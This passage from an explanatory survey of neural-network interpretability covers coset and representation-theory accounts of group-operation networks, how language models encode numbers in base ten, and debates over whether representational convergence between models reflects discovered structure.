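A broader description is meant to cover both methods. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. One can therefore add 8 and 12 modulo 15 by adding their remainders separately. Modulo 3, the remainders are 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Modulo 5, they are 3 and 2, which add up to 0. The only number from 0 to 14 with remainders 2 and 0 is 5, so 8 + 12 is 5 modulo 15.

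Among the numbers from 0 to 14, those with remainder 2 modulo 3 are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14. They form a coset, the set made by combining one fixed element, here 2, with every member of a subgroup, here the multiples of 3. A subgroup is a subset of a group that is closed under the group's operation. The theorem doesn't help with addition modulo 59, because 59 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors.

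McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, introduce approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on the circle of some frequency. At frequency 17, adjacent numbers on the circle are 7 apart, so 56, 4, 11, 18 and 25 form an approximate coset around 11. In their account, each neuron is active only on such a set or on combinations of them. At another frequency, the set around 11 has mostly different members, so a few frequencies together identify the answer.

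A network needs several frequencies to separate the correct answer clearly from its rivals. With Clock logits at frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its closest rivals 0.994, so a little noise could put a rival ahead. With equally weighted Clock logits at frequencies 17, 3 and 44, which Zhong and colleagues found in their Pizza network, the correct answer scores 3 and its closest rivals 1.94.

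McCracken and colleagues prove that the required number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus $n$. By their formula, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the correct sum modulo 59 more than 0.4 above every wrong one. For a modulus a hundred times as large, eight are enough for the same guarantee. When they trained networks on many moduli, both prime and composite, the number of learned frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

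This prediction matters because the description is otherwise very flexible. An approximate coset can have as few as three members or include every number, so it is not surprising that one definition fits many networks. The name also overstates what the networks do, since they do not compute remainders modulo smaller numbers when the modulus is prime. The logarithmic rule has exceptions. Networks with a single hidden layer that receive the labels without a trained embedding tend to learn all the frequencies, which would be 29 when the modulus is 59.

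### Even and odd shuffles

The same dispute is sharper for groups in which order matters. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a third, has a neutral element and lets every member be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form the group $S_5$, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the result of combining two shuffles.

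They described the result with group representations, which differ from a network's learned representations. A group representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all the matrices into smaller independent blocks. For modular addition, the irreducible representations other than the constant one are rotations, one for each frequency. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations. One is constant. Another, the sign representation, assigns $+1$ to even shuffles (those made of an even number of two-card swaps) and $-1$ to odd ones. A third, the standard representation, uses $4 \times 4$ matrices.

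In their reading, the network stores $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. For rotations it equals $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Clock formula is a special case.

In the main network Chughtai and colleagues studied, the traces of just the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that encodes the product $\rho(ab)$ in the standard representation raised the error from almost zero to above the level of random guessing. Across 50 seeds, networks most often learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned others. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, because the networks share a family of solutions but differ in which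 ones they use.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. The simplest example of both readings uses even and odd shuffles. One neuron receives $+1$ for an even left shuffle and $-1$ for an odd one, and $-1$ for an even right shuffle and $+1$ for an odd one. It adds the two values and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. A second neuron does the same with all the signs reversed.

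| Left | Right | Combined | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Even | 0 | 0 |
| Even | Odd | Odd | 2 | 0 |
| Odd | Even | Odd | 0 | 2 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 0 | 0 |

One could describe the two neurons as multiplying $+1$s and $-1$s, because 1 minus their total output is the sign of the combined shuffle. One could also describe them as detecting whether that shuffle is in the subgroup of even shuffles or in its other coset, the odd shuffles. No experiment on these neurons could distinguish between the two descriptions.

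### Where a card ends up

The sign only narrows 120 shuffles to 60. According to Stander and colleagues, other neurons track where single cards go. To check whether two shuffles together take a card from place 1 to place 5, one needs to know where the first shuffle puts that card and where the second shuffle gets the card it puts in place 5. The card ends up in place 5 exactly when these two places are the same.

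A neuron can compare two places by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracting one value from the other. The result is 0 when the places match. This type of neuron also outputs 0 for negative results, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to distinguish those from a match. The shuffles that move a card from place 1 to place 5 form a coset. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and checking which of them contain a shuffle determines the whole shuffle.

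Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. In over 99% of neurons, the values varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, usually far less. The researchers also tested a prediction that does not follow from the matrix account. If the neurons only need to detect zero, replacing their activation function with the absolute value should help, because each neuron then responds to mismatches in both directions. With this change, the average error fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$.

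They argue that the irreducible representations are a by-product of the cosets. A function with one value on even shuffles and another on odd ones must equal $u + v\,\text{sgn}$, where $u$ and $v$ are constants and sgn is the sign. The Fourier basis for groups uses irreducible representations in place of frequencies, and this function needs only two of the seven. A function that depends only on where one card goes has five possible values. Their average is a constant, and what remains belongs to the standard representation. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 average to zero, so this neuron's inputs belong entirely to the standard representation. Anyone who looks for irreducible representations will therefore find them, even if the network compares places and never multiplies matrices.

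But the two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. A shuffle can be written as a $5 \times 5$ matrix, with a 1 for each starting place and destination that it connects and a 0 for every other pair. The 25 entries record membership in Stander and colleagues' cosets. Multiplying two such matrices combines the shuffles, and a change of coordinates splits each matrix into a constant and the standard representation. This may be why Chughtai and colleagues could extract the matrices from the neurons almost exactly, while Stander and colleagues, apart from the sign, found no evidence that the network stores or multiplies them.

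### A proof as a test of an explanation

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure missing from both earlier accounts. For each irreducible representation that a network uses, its weights contain a small set of points that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For four cards, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five cards, five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron uses the projections of these points onto a line, and every pair of points has at least one neuron.

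They prove that a function on the group has this form exactly when it belongs to a single irreducible representation and is constant on the cosets of some subgroup. So Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. had both described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together.

The new description also explains why networks learn the standard representation of $S_5$ much more often than the other irreducible representation with $4 \times 4$ matrices, which had been a puzzle. The standard representation's smallest set has 5 points and requires $5^2 = 25$ neurons, while the other's has at least 10 points and requires at least 100 neurons. How often networks learn each representation follows the size of its smallest set, not the size of its matrices.

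To compare their description with the coset account, Wu and colleagues turned both into proofs about how accurate a network is. Checking all 14,400 pairs of shuffles also proves its accuracy, but requires no understanding of how it works. A good description should give a shorter proof:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the description exactly.
2. Calculate how far its correct logit is ahead of every wrong one. If the idealised network fully respects the group's symmetry, one pair of inputs is enough, because the lead is the same for all pairs.
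3. Calculate the largest possible difference between the logits of the real and the idealised network.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must get all of them right.

A false description weakens the guarantee but can't make it false, because a poor match with the real network increases the difference in step 3.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on $S_5$. Proofs based on their own description guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every pair. For roughly half of the networks, these proofs guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks didn't fit the description, for instance because some pairs of points had no neuron. Proofs based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues admit that the coset proofs may have been more pessimistic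 than necessary, so this result doesn't refute the coset account.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew did not fit the coset account, and the results pointed in the same direction, so the interventions were weaker evidence for cosets than they had seemed. A short proof is better evidence, but it does not show that a description is the only correct one, because another might lead to an equally short proof.

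### What the group fixes

In these experiments, the random seed affects which frequencies or irreducible representations a network uses. Its design affects how many it uses and whether the neurons' inputs form a disc or a torus. The analyst's choice of waves can make the same network look simple or very complicated. But in nearly all the networks that generalise, most neurons each work with a single frequency or irreducible representation.

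The group's symmetry can explain this. A group's table completely determines its irreducible representations, apart from the choice of coordinates for the matrices, so the structure comes from the table. A table filled in at random would be a useful comparison, because knowing 30% of its entries would give no information about the rest, and a network could only guess them.

Individual networks don't always respect this symmetry fully. In modular addition, adding 1 to both $a$ and $c$ doesn't affect whether $c$ is the right answer. It also leaves the Clock's logits unchanged, but it changes the Pizza's because they also depend on $a-b$. The symmetry limits which building blocks are useful but does not determine every step of the calculation.

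These results are the strongest evidence so far that networks can find structure that nobody put into their inputs. They also depend on advantages that researchers rarely have elsewhere. The tables are small, exact and complete, and mathematicians had classified their irreducible representations long before anyone trained a network on them. The proofs by Wu and colleagues guarantee a share of correct answers, so someone must already know the correct answers. Even with these advantages, Wu and colleagues could explain only about half of their networks.

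Multiplication shows how the same methods could fail in an unfamiliar domain. The networks looked disorderly until researchers tried the right waves, which they could find because they knew that the task was multiplication and that logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If a network trained on biological data used every frequency equally, researchers would have no such hint. They could not easily tell whether the network had found no simple structure or whether they were looking at it in the wrong basis.

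## What models trained on human text inherit

Numbers in text have a base and units, unlike the tables of sums in the modular-addition experiments. Someone who writes that a tower is 324 metres tall has chosen to report its height, chosen a unit and written the number in base 10. A language model trained on such sentences may learn the writers' habits as well as facts about towers.

Numbers are a good case for telling mathematical structure apart from human framing, because we know exactly which of their properties depend on notation. The number 21 is a multiple of 7 however it is written, but its last digit depends on the base, since in base 12 it is written 19.

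Llama 3's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The network therefore receives 375 as one arbitrary label, much as the modular-addition networks received 20 and 50. The label does not show the digits 3, 7 and 5. If researchers find these digits inside the network, it must have learned them from the way people use numbers.

### Digits in a network that receives none

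Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the errors Llama 3 8B makes in addition. They gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong and the others right. A network that stored totals as slightly noisy quantities would usually miss by 1 or 2 instead.

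They then trained probes to read each digit of a number as a point on a circle with ten positions, where 9 is next to 0. They did the same for other bases, with seven positions for base 7, for example. In base 10, the probes read every digit correctly for 91% of the numbers. The figure was 92% for Mistral 7B, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so decimal digits appear with either tokenizer. In most other bases, the figure was 20% or less. It was higher in base 5, probably because 5 divides 10, so a number's last decimal digit determines its last digit in base 5.

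To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change it by 5. In the prompt "375 + 0 =", flipping the tens digit should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A random number would match 0.1% of the time. The model therefore makes some use of the circles, but probably also stores the number in other ways.

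### Waves with decimal periods

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found the same decimal structure in the form of waves. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older language model, to add two numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. Its layers raised and lowered the logits of possible answers in waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 favours all even numbers or all odd ones, and a wave of period 10 favours all numbers with a particular last digit. Much slower waves favour numbers of roughly the right size. For 15 + 93, the slow waves favour numbers near 108, and the fast ones distinguish 108 from its neighbours.

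Accuracy fell to 6% when Zhou and colleagues filtered out the slow waves throughout the network, and to 27% when they filtered out the fast waves. The errors also fitted this account. The model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 when slow waves were removed from the layers of neurons, and by less than 6 when fast waves were removed from attention.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the same design on the same sums from random starting weights, without first training it on text. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and the fast waves didn't appear. Neither ordinary addition nor the labels of single-token numbers have a base, so the decimal periods must have come from the text. They also helped with addition. GPT-2-small, a smaller model, got only 54% of new sums right when trained from scratch, but 100% when it started with number embeddings already trained on text.

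Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined size and waves into a single shape. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activations for a number $a$ as weighted sums of

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

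With one period, this is a helix, like a spiral staircase on which $a$ gives the height and the wave gives the direction. To test this description, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the helix's values for the right number. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the right number's real activations and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms.

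Kantamneni and Tegmark say they chose the period of 100 both because the wave was strong and because "our number system is base 10", so the period comes partly from the researchers. On division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the same number of directions found without a formula, so the models probably have further number structure that the helix misses.

### An algorithm or many rules of thumb

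Kantamneni and Tegmark believe the models add by rotating these helices, as in the Clock algorithm, but could not isolate the step that combines the angles. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the models use no single algorithm. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for arithmetic, and many of them followed simple rules. One neuron is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the logits of all answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even.

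Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of these neurons into such types. When they switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. They found similar "bags of heuristics" in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

The two accounts overlap, much like the matrix and coset accounts of the card-shuffling networks. A neuron that receives a sum of waves can respond to a range or to even numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with such sums and kept about 75% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they may have imposed human abstractions on the model, because they defined the types of rule by looking at plots for patterns a person would recognise.

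### Decimal waves in a simple count

A peak in a Fourier spectrum is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and the same peaks in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. The likely reason is that people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than numbers such as 47 and 103.

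They therefore used a stricter test, checking whether a linear probe could predict a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained transformers with about 300 million weights on web text, altering how numbers appeared in it. The table converts their scores, which correct for guessing, into plain accuracy.

| Training text | Last digit read correctly |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87% |
| Each number appears with text but no other numbers | about 50% |
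| Numbers come from other documents, in their original order | 36% |
| Each number is a random draw with the usual frequencies | about 10%, as by guessing |

All four networks had the decimal peaks. An LSTM trained on the unchanged text had stronger peaks, but the probe read the last digit from it no better than chance. The peaks follow from how often people write each number, but whether the probe can read the last digit depends on the contexts in which people write the number and on the network's architecture.

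Fu and colleagues conclude that inferring learned structure from a spectrum is unreliable, and they name two earlier studies that did so, one on grokking by Nanda, Chan and colleagues and one by Zhou and colleagues. Their criticism is somewhat unfair, because both studies also removed the waves and found that the networks then failed.

### Changing the base and the tokens

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to six digits, written in three bases, and tested which remainders a probe could read.

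| Base | Remainders that a probe could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | after division by 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | after division by 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

Someone who compared only bases 10 and 15 might have concluded that 5 is special to numbers themselves. Base 16 shows that it isn't.

Fu and colleagues explain the pattern with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 10 splits into 2 and 5, and 15 into 3 and 5, but 16 can't be split into smaller coprime factors. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies. The base-16 network may still have an orderly method, because the networks that add modulo 59 also use arbitrary frequencies, and a probe for even numbers would probably fail on them too.

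If ordinary addition has no base, the base must come from how the tokenizer splits numerals. Suppose it splits the numbers in 457,812 + 231,405 into groups of three digits. To get the last group of the answer, the network has to add 812 and 405 and drop the thousand, which leaves 217. This is addition modulo 1000, and the remainders that suit it are those left after dividing by a divisor of 1000, such as 2, 5 or 10. When Fu and colleagues used a tokenizer that made most six-digit numbers single tokens, neither the peaks nor the readable remainders appeared.

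Some designers build base ten into their models. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoder that represents numbers for a language model using waves whose periods are powers of ten, from a thousandth to a trillion. Finding a period of 10 in that model would only reflect the designers' choice.

### What would survive another base

Notation affects which facts about a number are easy to read from a network, though it doesn't change the facts themselves. The number 108 leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 10 and of 3 after division by 7, however we write it. Fu and colleagues tested this on fully trained language models. In the table, a score of 0 is no better than guessing, 100 is perfect, and small negative scores are noise.

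| Model | 2 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99 | 100 | −4 | −7 | −9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 11 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 92 | 84 |

All three models have learned the remainders that decimal notation shows in the last digit. Remainders for 3 and 9 can be found by adding up the digits, but 7 has no equally simple rule. DeepSeek-V3's score of 84 on remainders for 7 is therefore the best sign in these experiments that a text model can learn more about numbers than their notation makes obvious. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model, may have learned this from human-written multiplication tables or calendars.

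A number's size does not depend on the base either. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 would still cover an unbroken range in base 12, written as 106 to 130. By contrast, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's activations jump at 100, where numerals get a third digit. In base 12 this jump would presumably move to 144, which is written as 100.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested a milder change, from ordinary decimals to scientific notation, in which 570 becomes $5.7 \times 10^2$. A single linear probe on Mistral 7B could recover the logarithm of a number's size in both notations. Its $R^2$ was above 0.998 in one setting but only 0.51 in another, and the paper warns of overfitting to particular prompt formats. A noisy representation of size therefore seems to survive the change, though both notations use base 10.

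A stronger test would be to rewrite every numeral in the training text in base 12, but the decimal periods would probably remain. If each number that is a single token in Llama 3 kept its own token, one hundred would be written as 84, but the network would receive the same arbitrary label in the same sentences. Those sentences would still describe prices, percentages and anniversaries that people had set in tens. Only the input for longer numbers would change, because the tokenizer would split them in different places. To remove the decimal habits as well, we would need text by people who count in twelves.

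### Adding months in base 10

The decimal system can affect how a model handles even things that don't come in tens. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle, where moving six places from August would also lead to February.

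Researchers copied the relevant activations from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. In over 60% of cases, the model then answered with the full sum, such as 14, or with that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. If the model had tracked only the position in the 12-month cycle, its activations could not have distinguished 14 from 2. The same 28 neurons in one layer did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

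A probe does find the circle of months in the activations for the word "August". But where the model produces its answer, the circle appears only several layers after the addition. A researcher who had found only the circle would probably have been wrong about how the model adds.

### Maps from text

Language models also contain something like maps. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read locations and dates from the activations of Llama 2. According to a summary in *AdaptiveK* (2025), these representations were stable across prompts, shared by different types of entity, and encoded by specific neurons.

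A model trained only on text can have learned such a map only from what people wrote. We therefore need to know how closely the writing depends on the world, as we would with any measuring instrument. Much simpler programs produce similar maps. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Karkada and colleagues of word2vec, an older method that represents each word by the words that tend to appear near it. Word2vec arranges months, years and places in much the same way as large models do. Karkada and colleagues trace this to a symmetry in the text: how often two months appear together depends on the gap between them, not on which months they are. A program can therefore arrange the months in a circle without knowing anything about seasons.

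In 2012 Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Middle-earth doesn't exist, so a map recovered from the text shows only that the writing is spatially consistent. Text about Paris and Rome is consistent because the cities have fixed positions, which travellers and surveyors reported.

Researchers could test whether a model has learned where places are or where people think they are by using places that people often get wrong. Reno, Nevada, is slightly west of Los Angeles, but many people assume it is to the east because Nevada is east of California. A model that placed Reno correctly would have learned from text that depends on measurements. It might simply have memorised coordinates, though, since reference works print the latitude and longitude of most cities. To check, researchers could remove such passages from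 the training text and retrain the model, much as Fu and colleagues did with numbers.

### New theorems in human definitions

New mathematical results from language models do not show how the models represent mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by one of its models, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The results may be new, but they use definitions that people wrote, and without those neither mathematicians nor Lean could check them. The validity of a Lean proof does not depend on the activations that produced it, so researchers would have to examine the model's activations while it searches for a proof to find out whether it works with the same concepts as the proof. The method can't always be inferred from the answer. In the months example, the answer "February" does not show that the model first calculated 14.

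## Whether agreement between networks shows that structure was discovered

When a single network contains a familiar quantity, one can usually find a human choice that might have put it there. Agreement between many networks seems to offer a way around this problem:

1. Networks that different people train, on different data and with different designs, come to represent things in similar ways.
2. No human choice that the networks share explains the similarity.
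3. So the similarity comes from the world that all the data describe.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second premise. If the same engraver marks two thermometers in Celsius, their readings will agree to the degree, but this doesn't show that the Celsius scale is a property of water.

### Counting shared neighbours

Nothing links the first activation of one network to the first activation of another, so researchers compare which inputs each network places close together. To measure mutual nearest neighbours, they give two networks the same $n$ inputs and list each input's $k$ closest neighbours in each. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two lists for input $i$, the score is the share of neighbours that the lists have in common:

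$$\frac{|A_1\cap B_1| + |A_2\cap B_2| + \cdots + |A_n\cap B_n|}{n\,k}$$

Suppose two networks represent each of five pictures by a single number, and $k$ is 1.

| Picture | First network | Nearest | Second network | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | dog | 0 | dog |
| Dog | 2 | wolf | 1 | cat |
| Wolf | 3 | dog | 3 | dog |
| Car | 10 | truck | 50 | truck |
| Truck | 12 | car | 60 | car |

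The nearest neighbours match for every picture except the dog, so the score is 0.8. Two unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1) = 0.25$ on average. The car and the truck are five times as far apart in the second network as in the first, but this does not affect the score. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), also runs from 0 to 1. It compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, so distances do affect it.

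### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The recent debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which claims that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then gave vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each picture and its caption, they compared the nearest neighbours, meaning the ten other items that each network represented most similarly. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision networks. The highest score was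 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is a lot.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of agreement between networks. The more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The third cause is an inductive bias the networks share, so any agreement it produces comes partly from how people build and train networks.

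They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world of separate events, in which every sensor records each event without loss. Some networks learn to tell which observations occur close together in time. Up to a constant, the similarity these networks assign to events $a$ and $b$ approaches

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Two events that occur together four times as often as chance would predict get a similarity of $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. Lossless sensors don't change how often events occur together, so cameras and text would give the same similarities $K$ if both were lossless. As a partial check, Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the same arrangement of colours from images as from text.

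Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions and photographs lose information. The probabilities also depend on what people photograph and write about, and on a human choice of how close in time two events must be to count as occurring together. Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often try to imitate human thinking and choose designs that suit the available hardware, and that both habits could produce convergence.

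### Scores that rise by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that large networks can look alike for purely statistical reasons. If networks have more activations than there are test inputs, even unrelated ones can get a high CKA similarity score. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score highly by luck. Capable networks tend to be wider and deeper, so both effects can raise their scores.

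To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that each picture got some other picture's caption, and again took the best match between layers. They repeated this many times and found the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

For example, calibration changes a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 to 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, a weaker claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

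### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Those tests used only 1,024 pictures. In such a small set, two networks may pick the same neighbour for a car because the set contains only one other car. In a larger set, the vision network might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model might pick a caption about the same make of car.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original pictures as queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million image–text pairs. The average number of shared neighbours out of ten fell from 1.35 to 0.08. In a pool of a million pairs, stronger language models also no longer tended to score higher.

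*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly due to scale, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger pool are closer to the query, which makes the test stricter. This is correct, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the pool instead of the nearest ten. But scale doesn't fully explain the fall, because pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the stricter test.

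Text and image networks therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. More detailed captions improved the agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Broad agreement is also weak evidence against human framing, because people already use categories such as cars and dogs when they write captions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers have not agreed on what the representations should converge to, and that the measured alignment depends on the test inputs as well as the networks.

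### Links and distances

Unlike mutual nearest neighbours, CKA looks at all pairs of inputs and takes distances into account. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by connecting all the inputs in each network with the set of links that has the smallest total length, then checking which links two networks share. In the table of five pictures, both networks give the links cat–dog, dog–wolf, wolf–car and car–truck, so they agree completely on this measure despite their different distances.

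This measure covers the whole set of inputs, and it too generally rose with capability after calibration. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the scores fell and the rise with capability gradually flattened. Lower scores are expected from a stricter measure, but the flattening suggests that larger networks do not converge on distances as they do on links. The first premise therefore holds for some relations between inputs but not for whole representations. Similarly, in the bath experiment, changing the marks on the tube altered every reading but not the order of the baths.

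### What the networks share besides the world

Networks may also agree because they were trained on the same data. The 2025 paper *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports experiments that varied the overlap between two networks' training data while keeping the amount of data, the task and the architecture fixed. More overlap generally made the networks' representations more similar, as measured by CKA, and so did more overlap between their tasks. Many language and vision models learn from the same websites, where people write captions for the pictures they post.

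Narrow data can also increase agreement. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), networks trained only on pictures of places agreed more consistently than networks trained on a wider range of objects. The paper suggests that such networks may converge on specialised solutions rather than general representations of reality.

Networks may also agree because they share an objective. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites identifiability theorems that predict convergence when networks fully minimise certain objectives and the data arise in a suitable way. If those conditions hold, agreement is a good sign of discovery. But agreement can't show that the conditions hold, because networks that share a false assumption may agree too.

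Architecture alone can produce high similarity scores. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. They also found that 14 models resembled one another more on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If models agreed because they represented reality correctly, one would expect the opposite. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because fewer methods lead to a correct answer.

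Usama and Chang did not calibrate their scores against shuffled pairs, and with only about 200 problems in each group, the chance level was probably high. The scores therefore do not reliably measure how similar the models are, but they still show that CKA can be high without any training.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training method. Nearly all the networks learned through small weight changes that reduced an error, so a bias in that procedure could affect all of them.

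Even if we could rule out every shared choice, the agreement might reflect only the data. If most photos of cows also show grass, networks trained on different photo collections may all represent cows and grass as similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection, that the Platonic hypothesis might lead us to mistake a spurious correlation for genuine representation.

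### Molecules and materials

Scientific models seem a better test because they describe atoms rather than pictures people chose to take. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models. Some take the positions of atoms as input, and others take molecules written as strings of characters, proteins or ordinary language.

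On small molecules, models given strings agreed with models given atomic positions more than language models agree with vision models. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that these molecules were close to their most stable shapes, so the strings contain most of the relevant information. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the most accurate model.

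On materials like those in their training data, weak models' representations differed from one another, and models tended to be more alike when they shared a training dataset than when they shared an architecture. On large molecules unlike anything most of the models had seen, nearly all of them produced similar representations that lacked important chemical information, and those that shared an architecture were the most alike. They agreed because they had missed the same information, so agreement alone doesn't show that models have discovered structure.

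MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and they point out that another model did much better on a more varied benchmark. Without such independent evidence, anyone could defend the claim of convergence by dismissing as a failure any accurate model that represents molecules differently.

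The networks may also agree because they learned from similar calculations. Most of the materials models were trained on energies that researchers had calculated with versions of PBE, an approximation to quantum mechanics, rather than measured in a laboratory. If PBE is wrong about some material, models that reproduce its results accurately will share the error. MACE-OFF learned from a different approximation and from different molecules, and either difference might explain why it disagrees with the other models.

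### A thousand networks and two theories

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, asked whether networks trained on the same motions arrive at the same theory. Their design, MASS, includes Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks as special cases but doesn't fix either theory's equation in advance. Each "scientist" is a copy of the design with a different random seed.

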